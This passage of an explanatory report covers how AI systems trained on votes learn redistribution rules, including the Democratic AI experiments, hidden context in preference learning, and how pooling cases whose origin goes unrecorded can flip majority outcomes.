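| An explicit option not to redistribute | +0.14 | about +0.33 |
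| Talking to the ordinary chatbot, average of 30 decisions | not measured | about 0.11 towards the other side |

Among Americans, the menu's effect was therefore about 70 percent as large as the origin's. The percentage is lower if the menu is compared with the 60-country study, where the origin changed the Gini by 0.31. The menu experiment is uncertain enough that its effect could be as large as the American origin effect or close to zero. The chatbot's effect is smaller, and it moves the two sides in opposite directions, so the average choice hardly changes. Narrow equity can't be compared on this scale, because Exley and Kessler's subjects could choose between only three small adjustments. Narrow equity was common, but in the case above it created a Gini of only 0.08.

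None of this undermines the finding that people accept more inequality from performance than from luck. In those experiments, spectators who judged different origins saw the same menu, so the menu cannot explain why their answers differed. But the menu can shift how much inequality people accept overall, which may partly explain why the American samples described earlier differed so much.

Combining data from different menus is riskier. Telle and Tjøtta's spectators left a Gini of 0.56 after a lottery when they had the option not to redistribute. Americans in the American–Norwegian experiment left the same Gini after a performance win, without that option. A developer who pooled these two sets of answers would find no effect of the origin. Telle and Tjøtta studied only lotteries, so their experiment doesn't show whether the option would also have raised the inequality people accept from performance.

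### Framings that carry information

Some changes in presentation affect people's judgments because they suggest something about the inequality's origin. With the random multipliers described earlier, for example, most of the effect disappeared once spectators learned the odds. Telling people the full origin tests for this. The effect disappears if they were using the presentation as information about the origin, accurate or not, and remains if they were responding to something else.

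By this test, the extra question and the choice of token are irrelevant to the origin of the inequality. Telle and Tjøtta's spectators knew that a lottery had picked the winner, and Exley and Kessler's subjects knew that the holdings were random. A developer who wants an AI system to respond to the origin of inequality would not want it to reproduce either effect.

Both of Telle and Tjøtta's versions described the lottery winner as someone who "earned 400 bonus points from working". Some spectators seem to have taken this literally. One who left the winner everything explained that "person x clearly put in the effort and should be rewarded", though both workers had done the same task for the same ten minutes. Because both versions used this wording, it cannot explain the difference between them, but it may have made a lucky win look earned. A model given only the split and the label "lottery"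 could not detect that effect.

Conlon and Schwardmann came across a more dramatic case by accident. In one decision, participants chose the smallest payment they would accept instead of a carbon offset. Someone who values the offset should ask for more, but the buttons wrongly described a smaller payment as "valuing the offset more". Participants whose conversations showed the most concern for the environment asked for $1.61 on average, while those who showed the least asked for $4.18. Participants seemed to notice the contradiction in only 3 of 347 conversations. The study had no correctly labelled version for comparison, but the most likely explanation is that people followed the label. Someone who saw only the amounts would conclude that the participants most concerned about the environment valued the offset least.

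A chatbot's advice can be informative even if it only reminds people of facts they already have. In one published conversation about the contest prize, the participant leaned towards giving the loser less, and the ordinary chatbot repeatedly brought up the 25 percent chance of a coin flip. The participant already knew this number but may not have given it much thought. A reminder of how the inequality arose seems a better reason to change one's mind than a compliment. Such reminders become a problem when the chatbot chooses them to suit the user, mentioning the coin flip to people who want to give more and the winner's effort to those who want to give less.

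Timing is the hardest case to classify. A fair coin toss gives two people the same chance before it lands and leaves them with unequal amounts afterwards. Naecker and co-authors (2020) found that people most commonly chose the option with fair chances when they decided before the uncertainty was resolved, and switched to the option with the fairer outcome when they decided after it. Someone who judges only final outcomes would call this inconsistent, because the time of asking should make no difference, while someone who thinks a fair procedure has value of its own would see two different questions. A developer who chooses between training on advance votes about a rule and training on judgments of its results therefore takes a side in that disagreement.

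## How did an AI learn a redistribution rule that won majority votes?

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a neural network to share out money in an online game and scored it by how many simulated players voted for its rule. Real players preferred the rule to three standard ones and to the decisions of trained human referees. The rule pays players mainly by the fraction of their starting money they contribute, and pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. But about two-thirds of its winning margin over the strongest rival came from games in which everybody started with the same amount, so the votes are weaker evidence about how people want to treat unequal starting positions.

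### Four players and a shared fund

The game is a public goods game, like the one with fines described earlier. In each round, one player, the "head", receives 10 coins. The other three, the "tails", each receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins, with the amount fixed for the group. (At 10 coins, the head and tails start equal.) Players contribute coins to a common fund and keep the rest. The fund is multiplied by 1.6, and a redistribution mechanism, meaning a fixed rule that turns endowments and contributions into payouts, divides it among the players, not necessarily equally.

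Koster and colleagues started from three rules:

- The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund into equal shares.
- The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times their own contribution.
- The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund according to the fraction of their endowment that each player contributed, so that players answer for their choices and not for their starting position.

Like the libertarians in earlier sections, the libertarian rule moves no money between players. None of the rules redistributes the coins that players keep, so even the strict egalitarian rule can leave people with very unequal amounts.

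Suppose the head contributes 5 of 10 coins and each tail contributes 2 of 2. The contributions total 11 coins, and the fund grows to 17.6. The table shows how each rule divides the fund, what players hold at the end of the round (including the coins they kept), and the resulting Gini coefficient. The endowments alone have a Gini of 0.38.

| Rule | Payout to head | Payout to each tail | Head ends with | Each tail ends with | Gini |
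| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 0.17 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 0.33 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 0.08 |

All three rules belong to one family with two adjustable numbers, *v* and *w*. The payout to player *i* is

*y* = *v* × *y*(rel) + (1 − *v*) × *y*(abs)

where

*y*(abs) = 1.6 × [*w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *c*′]

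*y*(rel) = 1.6 × (*C* / *P*) × [*w* × *ρ* + (1 − *w*) × *ρ*′]

Here *c* is the player's own contribution in coins, and *ρ* is that contribution as a fraction of the player's endowment. *c*′ and *ρ*′ are the corresponding averages for the other three players. *C* is the sum of everyone's contributions and *P* is the sum of everyone's fractions, so *C* / *P* converts fractions back into coins and makes the payouts add up to the fund.

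The number *w* sets how much a payout depends on the player's own contribution, and *v* sets whether contributions count as coins or as fractions. The libertarian rule has *w* = 1 and *v* = 0, and the liberal egalitarian rule has *w* = 1 and *v* = 1. The strict egalitarian rule has *w* = 1/4, which gives all four contributions the same weight, so *v* makes no difference. In the worked round, *C* is 11 and *P* is 3.5, so under the liberal egalitarian rule a player who contributes everything gets 1.6 × 11 / 3.5, or about 5.0 coins. The head, who contributed half, gets half as much.

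### Why the head might stop contributing

Each rule affects how much players contribute in later rounds. Under the strict egalitarian rule, a contributed coin adds 1.6 coins to the fund but the contributor gets back 0.4, so a selfish player gives nothing. Under the libertarian rule, the contributor gets back all 1.6, so a selfish player gives everything.

The liberal egalitarian rule creates a problem for the head. In the worked round the head ends with 7.5 coins, but would have had 10 by contributing nothing. Contributing everything would be worse still. All four players would then have contributed their whole endowment, and each would get a quarter of the fund, 6.4 coins. If each tail has *e* coins and everyone contributes everything, the head ends with

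1.6 × (10 + 3*e*) / 4

which is more than 10 only if *e* is above 5. So a head whose tails contribute everything gains by joining in when they have 6 or 8 coins each, but loses when they have 2 or 4.

People behaved roughly as expected from this arithmetic. In a first experiment with 756 players, Koster and colleagues found that contributions fell over ten rounds under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tails with 2 or 4 coins quickly learned to contribute, while their heads' contributions stayed flat. Heads contributed more when the tails had as many coins as they did. A rule that wins the tails' votes by paying them generously can therefore leave less money to share.

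### What players knew about their positions

The researchers assigned the positions at random, and nobody tested whether the same rule would win if the heads had earned their 10 coins.

It is less clear how the players thought their positions had been assigned. The researchers told them that their endowment would stay the same throughout. According to the instructions that Koster and colleagues quote in a preprint of the paper, points would depend on a player's own decisions and those of others, but the quoted instructions include no explanation of how positions were assigned. Players could see the inequality in a chart after each round, which showed how many coins every player had kept and contributed. Many probably guessed that the computer had assigned the positions arbitrarily, but the experiment did not measure this.

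The screens also presented equal sharing as the default. In the first ten rounds, players had no referee and received equal shares of the fund. They then played ten rounds under "referee A" and ten under "referee B", each of which applied a different rule. In these rounds, the screen showed the equal split as the "original" earnings, next to the earnings after the referee had acted. In the worked round, a tail under the libertarian referee would have seen 4.4 coins turn into 3.2, as though the referee had taken 1.2 coins. Under the liberal egalitarian referee, the tail would have seen a gain and the head a loss.

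The strict egalitarian referee appeared to do nothing, because the two sets of earnings were identical. Players rated this referee as less transparent and predictable than the AI's rule, although no rule is easier to predict than equal shares. Some players may have rated it lower because it seemed to do nothing, which would exaggerate the AI's lead over it.

Koster and colleagues chose this default partly to show players how free riding arises. To check that it didn't drive the results, they ran extra sessions with a block of libertarian rounds after the equal ones. They report almost identical behaviour and the same preference for the AI's rule in the conditions they checked, but they did not publish the data. Because the equal split still came first, the extra sessions don't show what players would have preferred if they had started with the libertarian split.

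### Training on simulated votes

A network that learns by trial and error needs far more games than people could play, so the researchers built simulated players and trained the network on them in a five-step loop.

1. **Collect play.** About 4,000 people played pilot versions of the game under various rules and endowments.
2. **Clone the players.** A neural network learned to predict how many coins a person would contribute next from the endowments, contributions and payouts so far. A separate formula predicted votes.
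3. **Optimise the rule.** A second network, the mechanism designer, adjusted its way of dividing the fund to win more of the clones' votes.
4. **Test on new people.** Real players tried the resulting rule and a rival, then voted.
5. **Repeat.** The new data improved the clones, and the researchers trained the designer again.

The voting formula is the preference model from the first section, with 1.4 × *R* as each rule's score. *R* is the sum of a player's payouts over the game, each divided by the player's endowment. The researchers chose this measure because it had best predicted votes in the pilots.

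Dividing by the endowment makes a coin count for much more to a tail than to the head. For a tail with 2 coins, one extra coin over the game raises *R* by 0.5, which increases the chance of winning that tail's vote from 50 to 67 percent. For the head, it raises *R* by 0.1, which increases the chance from 50 to 53 percent. If the game were only the worked round, the liberal egalitarian rule would have a 78 percent chance of winning each tail's vote against the libertarian rule and a 32 percent chance of winning the head's, or about 2.7 votes out of 4 on average.

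The formula leaves out what the other players receive, any view about who deserves what, and the coins a player keeps. So a head who contributed 10 coins and got 6.4 back would tend to vote for that rule over one where they had kept all 10. The clones' contributions may reflect people's sense of fairness, because the network imitated real play, but their votes depend only on their own payouts.

The designer also needed an opponent during training, so Koster and colleagues ran a tournament among nine rules from the *v* and *w* family, with the clones as voters. The liberal egalitarian rule beat every other and became the opponent, though it took only 53 percent of the votes against the libertarian rule.

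In each training step, the clones played 512 games under the designer's current rule and 512 under the liberal egalitarian rule, and cast 2,048 votes. The designer took 12 numbers as input (each player's endowment, contribution and fraction for the current round) and produced four shares that added up to 1. The training method then estimated how a small change to the network would alter the expected number of votes. The estimate took into account that moving money from the head to the tails raises the tails' payouts at once, but may also make the head's clone less likely to contribute in the next round. The method then changed the network slightly in the direction expected to win more votes, and repeated the step 10,000 times.

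The researchers deliberately gave the AI no memory of earlier rounds and made it apply the same rule to all four players. As a result, it couldn't penalize a player for contributing little in earlier rounds, and people could draw its whole policy as a simple chart.

### How real players voted

Real players cast 3,260 votes between the AI's rule and the three standard rules. Another 736 people compared the AI's rule with one trained on simulated "rational" players, and a smaller group compared the AI's rule with human referees. The table shows the share of votes for the AI's rule. The three columns on the right are calculated from vote counts in the charts by Koster and colleagues. For the libertarian rule and the human referees, these counts differ slightly from the totals in the text.

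| Rival | All votes | Heads, unequal games | Tails, unequal games | Everyone, equal games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% | 44% | 72% | 71% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% | 22% | 77% | 62% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% | 56% | 50% | 65% |
| Trained on rational players | 57.2% | 71% | 56% | 48% |
| Human referees | 62.4% | 45% | 69% | not tested |

The AI's rule beat the strict egalitarian and libertarian rules at every level of inequality. Its majorities came from the tails, who outnumbered the heads three to one. Most heads voted against it, and nearly four in five preferred the libertarian rule.

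The result against the liberal egalitarian rule is much closer. In the two most unequal settings, where tails had 2 or 4 coins, the AI's rule got 47.4 percent of the votes (48.8 percent by the counts in the chart), and Koster and colleagues report no reliable difference between the rules. When tails had 2 coins, 41 percent of them voted for the AI's rule, compared with 61 percent of heads. Across all the unequal games, the AI's rule got 51.8 percent of the votes, a lead small enough to be due to chance.

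In the equal games, the AI's rule won 64.5 percent of the votes. When everyone starts with 10 coins, measuring contributions as fractions is equivalent to measuring them in coins, so the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules are identical. The AI's rule beat both by similar margins. Since there was no starting inequality to correct, its advantage must have come from how it rewards high and low contributors.

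The clones did not predict this pattern. In the preprint's simulations, they gave the AI's rule 51 to 52 percent of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule at every level of inequality, while its share among real players ranged from 46 to 64.5 percent. The voting formula seems to have left out something people cared about, particularly when everyone started equal.

Within a group of four, each vote for a rule raised the chance that the group would play a final, paid block under it by 25 percentage points. A rule with three votes had a 75 percent chance, whereas it would have been certain to win an ordinary majority election. This gave players no reason to vote strategically. The designer was also rewarded for each vote it won, so the head's vote counted as much as any tail's. If it had been rewarded for winning elections instead, it would have had no reason to seek the head's vote once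 it had all three tails' votes, though it would still have needed the head's coins.

People mostly voted for the rule that paid them more. After voting, players answered seven questions about the two referees, such as which was fairer and which would leave everyone better off. In the preprint, Koster and colleagues report that the answer to "which referee will lead to you individually doing better" was by far the best predictor of votes. Answers about fairness, cooperation and the good of the group also predicted votes, but less strongly. This matches the earlier evidence that self-interest usually outweighs fairness for voters who know their own position.

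### The rule it found

The AI's rule is a neural network, so no short formula describes it exactly. The researchers worked out what it does by feeding it every combination of contributions and plotting how much of the fund went to the head player.

The plots mostly resemble the liberal egalitarian rule. A tail who contributes 2 of 2 coins counts for more than a head who contributes 5 of 10. The main difference is that a player who contributes less than about half their endowment gets almost nothing back. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, someone who contributes a fifth of their endowment still gets a fifth of what a full contributor gets.

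A crude version of the rule, which counts only the part of each player's fraction above one half, shows what the threshold does. In the worked round, the head contributed exactly half and gets nothing, while each tail gets 5.9 coins instead of 5.0. If the head contributes 8 coins instead of 5, the fund grows to 22.4 coins, of which the head gets 3.7 and each tail 6.2. The real rule is smoother, but it also penalizes low fractions and rewards high ones.

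Koster and colleagues say the resulting policy combines ideas from across the political spectrum, because it corrects for unequal endowments and is also strict with free riders. The correction is less of a discovery, since the strongest rule in the researchers' own family already paid players by the fraction of their endowment they contributed, and the designer had trained against that rule. The strictness comes from a threshold, which no rule in the *v* and *w* family has, so the designer must have found that feature itself.

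#### A rule trained on rational players

To test whether human data mattered, the researchers trained another designer on simulated players who adjusted their contributions each round to earn more. These players voted by the same formula as the clones, so only their contributions differed. In the unequal games, the resulting rule paid out mainly to the tails. Real heads soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, even the tails. Most tails and a large majority of heads preferred the rule trained on the clones. When everyone had 10 coins, players did not clearly prefer either rule.

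#### Human referees

The human referees were 61 people who had played the game before. Each trained for up to an hour on three practice games with the clones, then divided the fund for a real group in which the tails had 4 coins. Referees earned £2 for every vote they won. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers delayed the AI's decisions to match a human pace and didn't tell players which referee was a person.

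The AI's rule won 62.4 percent of the votes. (The chart's counts give 63.0 percent, and the preprint has 63.3.) Compared with the AI, the human referees responded less to what players contributed. They were more reluctant to leave the head with a very low payout, and they gave tails too little for contributing most of what they had. An hour's training and a cash incentive were not enough for the referees to match the AI, but the AI had practised on millions of simulated games, so the result doesn't rule out that people could learn to do as well.

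### Starting from a random rule

The AI designer trained against a rule from political philosophy that the researchers had chosen, which could explain why its own rule came out so similar to it. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) removed that influence in *HCMD-zero*. Their method starts with a randomly initialised network and uses no human-designed rival.

In each cycle, groups of four play two games with the same rule and endowments, then vote for the one they preferred. The games differ only in how people happened to act, but those differences are enough to show which kinds of payouts and contributions people like. New clones learn from all the votes and play collected so far, and the designer improves by competing for votes against copies of itself. Another group of people then plays under the improved rule. The model of votes is less restrictive than the earlier formula because it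 takes in the endowments, contributions and payouts of all four players.

The process settled after seven cycles, which involved 1,656 participants and cost about $40,000. It used 1,242 ten-round games, roughly a quarter of the number behind the first system. The final rule again paid players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, and it had a threshold, which appeared gradually. When tails had 8 coins and contributed 2 each, a head who contributed nothing got about 17 percent of the fund after the fourth cycle and 6 percent after the seventh.

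This is fairly good evidence that the AI's rule suits the game and the people who played it, and is not just a by-product of the chosen opponent. It is weaker evidence that people prefer the AI's rule to the liberal egalitarian one. New players gave the AI's rule 54.3 percent of their votes, almost the same as before, and its lead narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

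With this method, people have to live under early, nearly random rules so that the system can learn from their reactions, a drawback the first method partly avoids. This is harmless when a few pounds are at stake, but Balaguer and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous outside a game. They suggest limiting the rules a system may try or first training it on simulated data.

### What could go wrong outside the game

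*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a later review by much of the same team, covers the redistribution game along with systems that design auctions and taxes. The team uses the example of the AI Economist to explain why they think human data is worth collecting. That system set taxes in a simulated economy to maximise the product of total income and equality. Its simulated citizens were not modelled on real people, and it arrived at marginal tax rates that few governments would consider, above 50 percent for every income level and up to 80 percent for people on low incomes.

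Relying on human data creates what Tacchetti and colleagues call a paradox. A designer needs accurate clones to find a good rule, but people behave differently under different rules, so accurate clones require data collected under the good rule, which nobody has found yet. Balaguer and colleagues saw this problem when clones built from early cycles got steadily worse at predicting how people played in later ones. Repeated cycles reduce the problem, but clones can still perform poorly in situations unlike those in their training data. They may also miss sudden shifts in a whole group's behaviour, such as when a new habit spreads once enough people have taken it up.

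Participants who know that their votes and contributions will train a future rule also have a reason to act in ways that shift the rule in their favour, and neither method guards against this. The lottery over votes in the 2022 experiment removed the incentive to vote strategically between two finished rules, but not the incentive to distort the data used to train a new one.

The players in the 2022 study were crowdworkers in the United Kingdom and the United States. Countries differ widely in how much they accept inequality that comes from luck, so players elsewhere might have favored a different rule. Tacchetti and colleagues add that a simple majority can override legitimate minority views, and that learning from votes alone leaves out deliberation, institutions and elected leaders. They see the research as mostly a proof of concept and don't consider such rules ready for use on real wealth.

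In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, the same team (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) trained a system to maximise the total money players took home, without using votes. The system hands out endowments from a shared pool, players choose how much to return, and whatever they return grows by 40 percent. The pool can run dry, so the system has a memory and can adapt to what has happened so far. With real players, the total was about 150 percent higher than under the best of three simple rules, the one that paid people in proportion to what they had returned. The Gini was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 under that rule.

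The researchers then studied what the system did and wrote a simpler, understandable rule that imitated it. This rule sustained the pool equally well, and players preferred it to the original.

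## What does a system learn if its data leave out the origin?

A system whose training data leave out the origin of each inequality can learn only one rule for all origins, and that rule depends on the mix of cases in the data. Collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't help. The system needs cases with different origins and some way to tell which origin each case has.

### The same voters, opposite majorities

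Suppose a population is 50 percent meritocrats, 30 percent egalitarians and 20 percent libertarians. These shares match the worldwide figures reported by Il Sole 24 Ore. Those figures are doubtful, but the argument works with many other shares. One worker has 6 dollars and another has nothing. People vote on whether to change the split to 3–3 or to 4–2, with the 4 dollars going to the worker who is ahead.

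As in the earlier example of 100 spectators, the meritocrats decide the vote. The equal split gets 80 percent if a lottery picked the winner and 30 percent if the better worker won. The majority reverses in any population where neither the egalitarians nor the libertarians are a majority.

Suppose a developer collects votes only on lottery prizes. The 80 percent is the sum of the meritocrats and the egalitarians, so the developer can't tell from these votes how many there are of each. All four populations below would produce the same data.

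| Meritocrats | Egalitarians | Libertarians | Vote for 3–3 after a lottery | Vote for 3–3 after a performance win |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 80% | 30% |
| 25% | 55% | 20% | 80% | 55% |
| 0% | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |

Statisticians call this an identification problem, because several explanations fit the data equally well no matter how much data there is. A million more votes on lottery prizes would make the 80 percent estimate more precise, but support for redistribution after a performance win could still be anywhere from 0 to 80 percent. Votes on performance prizes alone show that 30 percent are egalitarians but don't separate meritocrats from libertarians, so support after a lottery could be anywhere from 30 to 100 percent.

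Labelling every case "lottery" would not help either, because a system can't learn the effect of something that never varies. If someone won the money through performance, the system would probably still divide it equally, as it had learned to do with lotteries, against the wishes of 70 percent of the population.

### Pooling the cases

A developer might instead collect both kinds of case but not record which is which. If a share *p* of the cases are lotteries, the support for 3–3 in the pooled data is

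0.8*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p*

This passes one half at *p* = 0.4. The majority in the data favours 4–2 below that point and 3–3 above it. The voters are the same throughout, so the developer's choice of cases determines which division the majority favours.

The formula given earlier for turning choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. With only two options, it reproduces the observed vote exactly. If a share *s* of voters prefer 3–3, the fitted scores satisfy

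*r*(3–3) − *r*(4–2) = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*))

When half the cases are lotteries, *s* is 0.55 and 3–3 scores 0.20 higher, so the system divides equally in every case. That matches 80 percent of the votes on lotteries and 30 percent of the votes on performance wins, or 55 percent overall. A system whose data included the origin would divide equally after lotteries and 4–2 after performance wins, matching 75 percent of all votes.

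| Share of lotteries | Support for 3–3 | Score of 3–3 minus score of 4–2 | Votes the best single rule agrees with | Votes a rule that uses the origin agrees with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 | 70% | 70% |
| 20% | 40% | −0.41 | 60% | 72% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 74% |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 75% |
| 80% | 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 78% |
| 100% | 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 80% |

Real populations have different thresholds. Based on the shares of participants who equalised each kind of prize in the American–Norwegian experiment, most decisions in each country's pooled data would be to equalise once lotteries made up about 34 percent of the cases in Norway and about 91 percent in the United States.

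Training can turn a narrow lead in the data into a nearly fixed rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that treats preference training as a form of voting. It gives the standard result for a policy that developers train to score highly but penalise for moving away from its starting point. Each action's chance is proportional to its starting chance times e^(*βr*), where *r* is the action's score and *β* is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the policy starts out equally likely to choose either split, and half the cases are lotteries. With *β* at 1, it chooses 3–3 in 55 percent of cases, matching the vote, and with *β* at 10, it does so in 88 percent.

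The threshold also depends on whether developers take the majority in each case before combining the cases. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce people's judgments of a case to the majority's answer and train on that. In this example, every lottery would then count entirely for 3–3 and every performance win for 4–2, which moves the threshold from 40 to 50 percent. If 45 percent of the cases were lotteries, training on the majority answers would produce the opposite rule from training on all the votes.

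Other features of the data can still indicate the origin when its label is left out. If the lottery prizes in the data happened to be larger than the performance prizes, a system could learn to equalise large gaps and leave small ones alone. It would do well on similar data, but it would also take half of a large prize from someone who had earned it.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied the general form of this problem in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They define hidden context as any information that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the model trained on that feedback. Hidden context can be who the person is, what instructions they had, or a fact about the case, such as the origin of an inequality.

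One of their examples is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80 percent of users lose 1 point of benefit from the information and 20 percent gain 10. The average user gains 1.2 points, but the chatbot learns to leave the information out because most users prefer that and comparisons don't record how much it matters to each of them.

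Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count if people compare every pair equally often. An option's Borda count is its average share of the vote against the other options. If an option won more often than the model predicted, raising its score would improve the fit, so at the best fit each option's predicted and actual average shares match. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the options in the same order as their actual averages.

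With three options, the Borda count can differ from the majority's choice, as in the first section's example of 100 people. Suppose voters can also leave the split at 6–0, and half the cases are lotteries. Egalitarians always rank 3–3 first and 6–0 last, and libertarians do the reverse. Meritocrats agree with the egalitarians about lotteries, but after a performance win they rank 4–2 first, 6–0 second and 3–3 last. The table shows the percentage of votes each split gets against each of the others.

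| Split | Against 3–3 | Against 4–2 | Against 6–0 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3–3 | – | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 4–2 | 45 | – | 80 | 62.5 |
| 6–0 | 45 | 20 | – | 32.5 |

The equal split beats both other options, but 4–2 has the highest average, so the model gives 4–2 the highest score. It would predict that 55 percent prefer 4–2 to 3–3, when only 45 percent do. Adding 6–0 to the menu also moves the threshold, even though 6–0 never wins. The model now gives 3–3 the highest score only if lotteries make up more than 60 percent of the cases.

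Near-duplicate options can also change which option wins. If the menu contained five almost identical versions of 4–2, such as $4.01–$1.99, each version's average would fall to about 54 percent and 3–3 would win. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and co-authors that gives less weight to options with many close neighbours, though someone still has to decide which options count as close.

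The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the egalitarians pretended to prefer the most unequal split, 6–0, to the 4–2 compromise, the average for 4–2 would fall to 47.5 percent and they would get the equal split. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues more generally that every method of learning from preferences amounts to a collective decision rule, so developers choose a voting rule when they choose a training formula.

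Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that a model still ranks options by their average value to people if the hidden context only adds random variation that is independent and similar for every option. The origin of an inequality affects the options differently, because learning that a lottery picked the winner makes 3–3 look better to a meritocrat and 4–2 look worse. Pooling is also harmless where everyone agrees, at least if the model can score each option freely. For instance, if all three groups preferred 3–3 to giving the loser everything, the model would learn that from any mix of cases.

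### Which remedies restore the origin?

The most direct remedy is to record the origin of the inequality in each case, include cases of each kind, and give the system the origin as an input. In the pooled example, the system would then learn separate sets of scores for lotteries and performance wins.

If nobody recorded the origin, a developer can still look for signs that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the model gives each option a range of possible scores instead of one score. They then calculate *r*², the share of the variation in scores that the model's inputs explain. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot responses in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. One version of the method gave an *r*² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two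 combined. The lower combined value was a correct sign that the data mixed two standards.

The ranges can also make a system more cautious. An ordinary model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response for 25 percent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Another version of the new method, which judged each response by the low end of its range, did so for 13 percent. Its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 percent.

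A low *r*² would be a useful warning for a redistribution system, but it wouldn't reveal what was missing. A 55–45 vote could come from the mixed population above judging equal numbers of lotteries and performance wins, or from 55 egalitarians and 45 libertarians, none of whom care about the origin. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) makes the related point that, for rankings, some different populations look identical to any measure based only on pooled pairwise comparisons.

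Asking each person more than one question can separate such populations. Halpern and colleagues report studies in which one comparison per person could not distinguish people who were all indifferent from people who split evenly into two opposed camps. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per person were enough to recover the different types of voter. For redistribution, the two questions should be about different origins, because two questions about lotteries would get the same answer twice. Someone who chooses 3–3 after a lottery and 4–2 after a performance win is a meritocrat, while someone who chooses 3–3 both times is an egalitarian.

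*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes sampling new person-task combinations from asking for more comparisons within the same combination. The lottery-only data are an extreme example of why more comparisons can't always replace new combinations.

Other recent proposals change how the votes count. *Differential Voting* (2026) replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with ones modelled on other voting rules, including one that ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Halpern and colleagues also describe Nash learning, which looks for the policy that does best against its strongest rival. If one option beats every other, Nash learning chooses it, and if the majority preferences form a cycle, it randomises among the options involved. In the three-split example, it would choose 3–3, the split that the majority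 in the pooled data prefers, but it would also do so after every performance win. These methods fix how the system adds up the votes, but the data still leave out the origin of the inequality.

Training several reward models instead of one could lead the developer to see a disagreement between people where there was mostly a difference between cases. Two models could reproduce a 55–45 vote by representing one camp that wants 3–3 and another that wants 4–2. But in the mixed population, the meritocrats' votes would be in both camps, because they vote differently in different cases.

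*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) includes a theorem about pooled preferences that resembles the 40 percent threshold, in that it depends on the share of the data that comes from a particular hidden context. A developer who can't recover the origin labels could at least estimate the mix of origins and check whether a plausible change in that mix would reverse the redistribution rule.

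### A rule trained only on random endowments

The AI that won majority votes in an online game learned only from inequality produced by chance. Koster and colleagues describe the assignment of endowments as "entirely random", unrelated even to the order in which players joined. Neither the simulated players nor the network that designed the rule had an input for how anyone got their endowment. Such an input would have made no difference, because every endowment was assigned at random.

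The AI's rule corrects for unequal endowments by paying players mainly for the fraction of their endowment they contribute. If the head player had earned the 10 coins, some players might think this correction went too far and prefer the libertarian rule, which pays by the number of coins contributed. The AI could not have learned of such a preference from its data.

No published experiment appears to have retrained or even retested such a rule with earned endowments, so this prediction is an inference. The review by Tacchetti and colleagues covers several follow-ups to the original study, but none of this kind. They also warn that the available ways of modelling players have identification problems.

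The effect could be much smaller than the swing from 80 to 30 percent in the example, because the players had money at stake and mostly voted for the rule that paid them more. The voting formula for the simulated players left out fairness, so simply retraining the system with earned endowments would not be a good test. The origin of the endowments could affect the new rule by changing how much people contributed, but the formula would not account for any change in what they thought was fair.

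The closest human experiment suggests that the origin would still matter somewhat. In *Equality, Equity and Incentives*, Balafoutas, Kocher and colleagues (2010) put people in groups of three with 5, 10 and 15 tokens. Either a quiz or a random draw determined who got how many. Members contributed tokens to a project that doubled them, and in half of the groups they voted on how to divide the proceeds. A share *α* went to members in proportion to their contributions, and the rest was split equally among all three.

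If everyone contributed everything, the final amounts were 10, 20 and 30 tokens with *α* at 1, and 17, 20 and 23 with *α* at 0.3. A selfish member gained from contributing whenever *α* was above 0.25, so in theory groups could choose a fairly equal division without discouraging contributions. Members voted mainly in their own interest, with those who had 15 tokens mostly wanting payment by contribution and those who had 5 wanting more equal shares. But when their histories were otherwise identical, both kinds of member voted for more equality if the endowments were random than if they came from the quiz.

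This supports the direction of the prediction but not its size. The groups also could not choose payment by the fraction of tokens contributed, which is the main feature of the AI's rule.

By a rough calculation, the effect could be large enough to reverse the majority's preference, but this is far from certain. In games with unequal endowments, 77 percent of tails and 22 percent of heads preferred the AI's rule to the libertarian one. With three tails for every head, the AI's rule would lose its majority if the tails' support fell by 18 points, to about 59 percent, and the heads' support stayed the same. In the Spanish tax experiment described earlier, low-paid members were 16 to 20 points more likely to vote for the low tax when the high-paid member had won a tournament, although self-interest may explain some of that difference.

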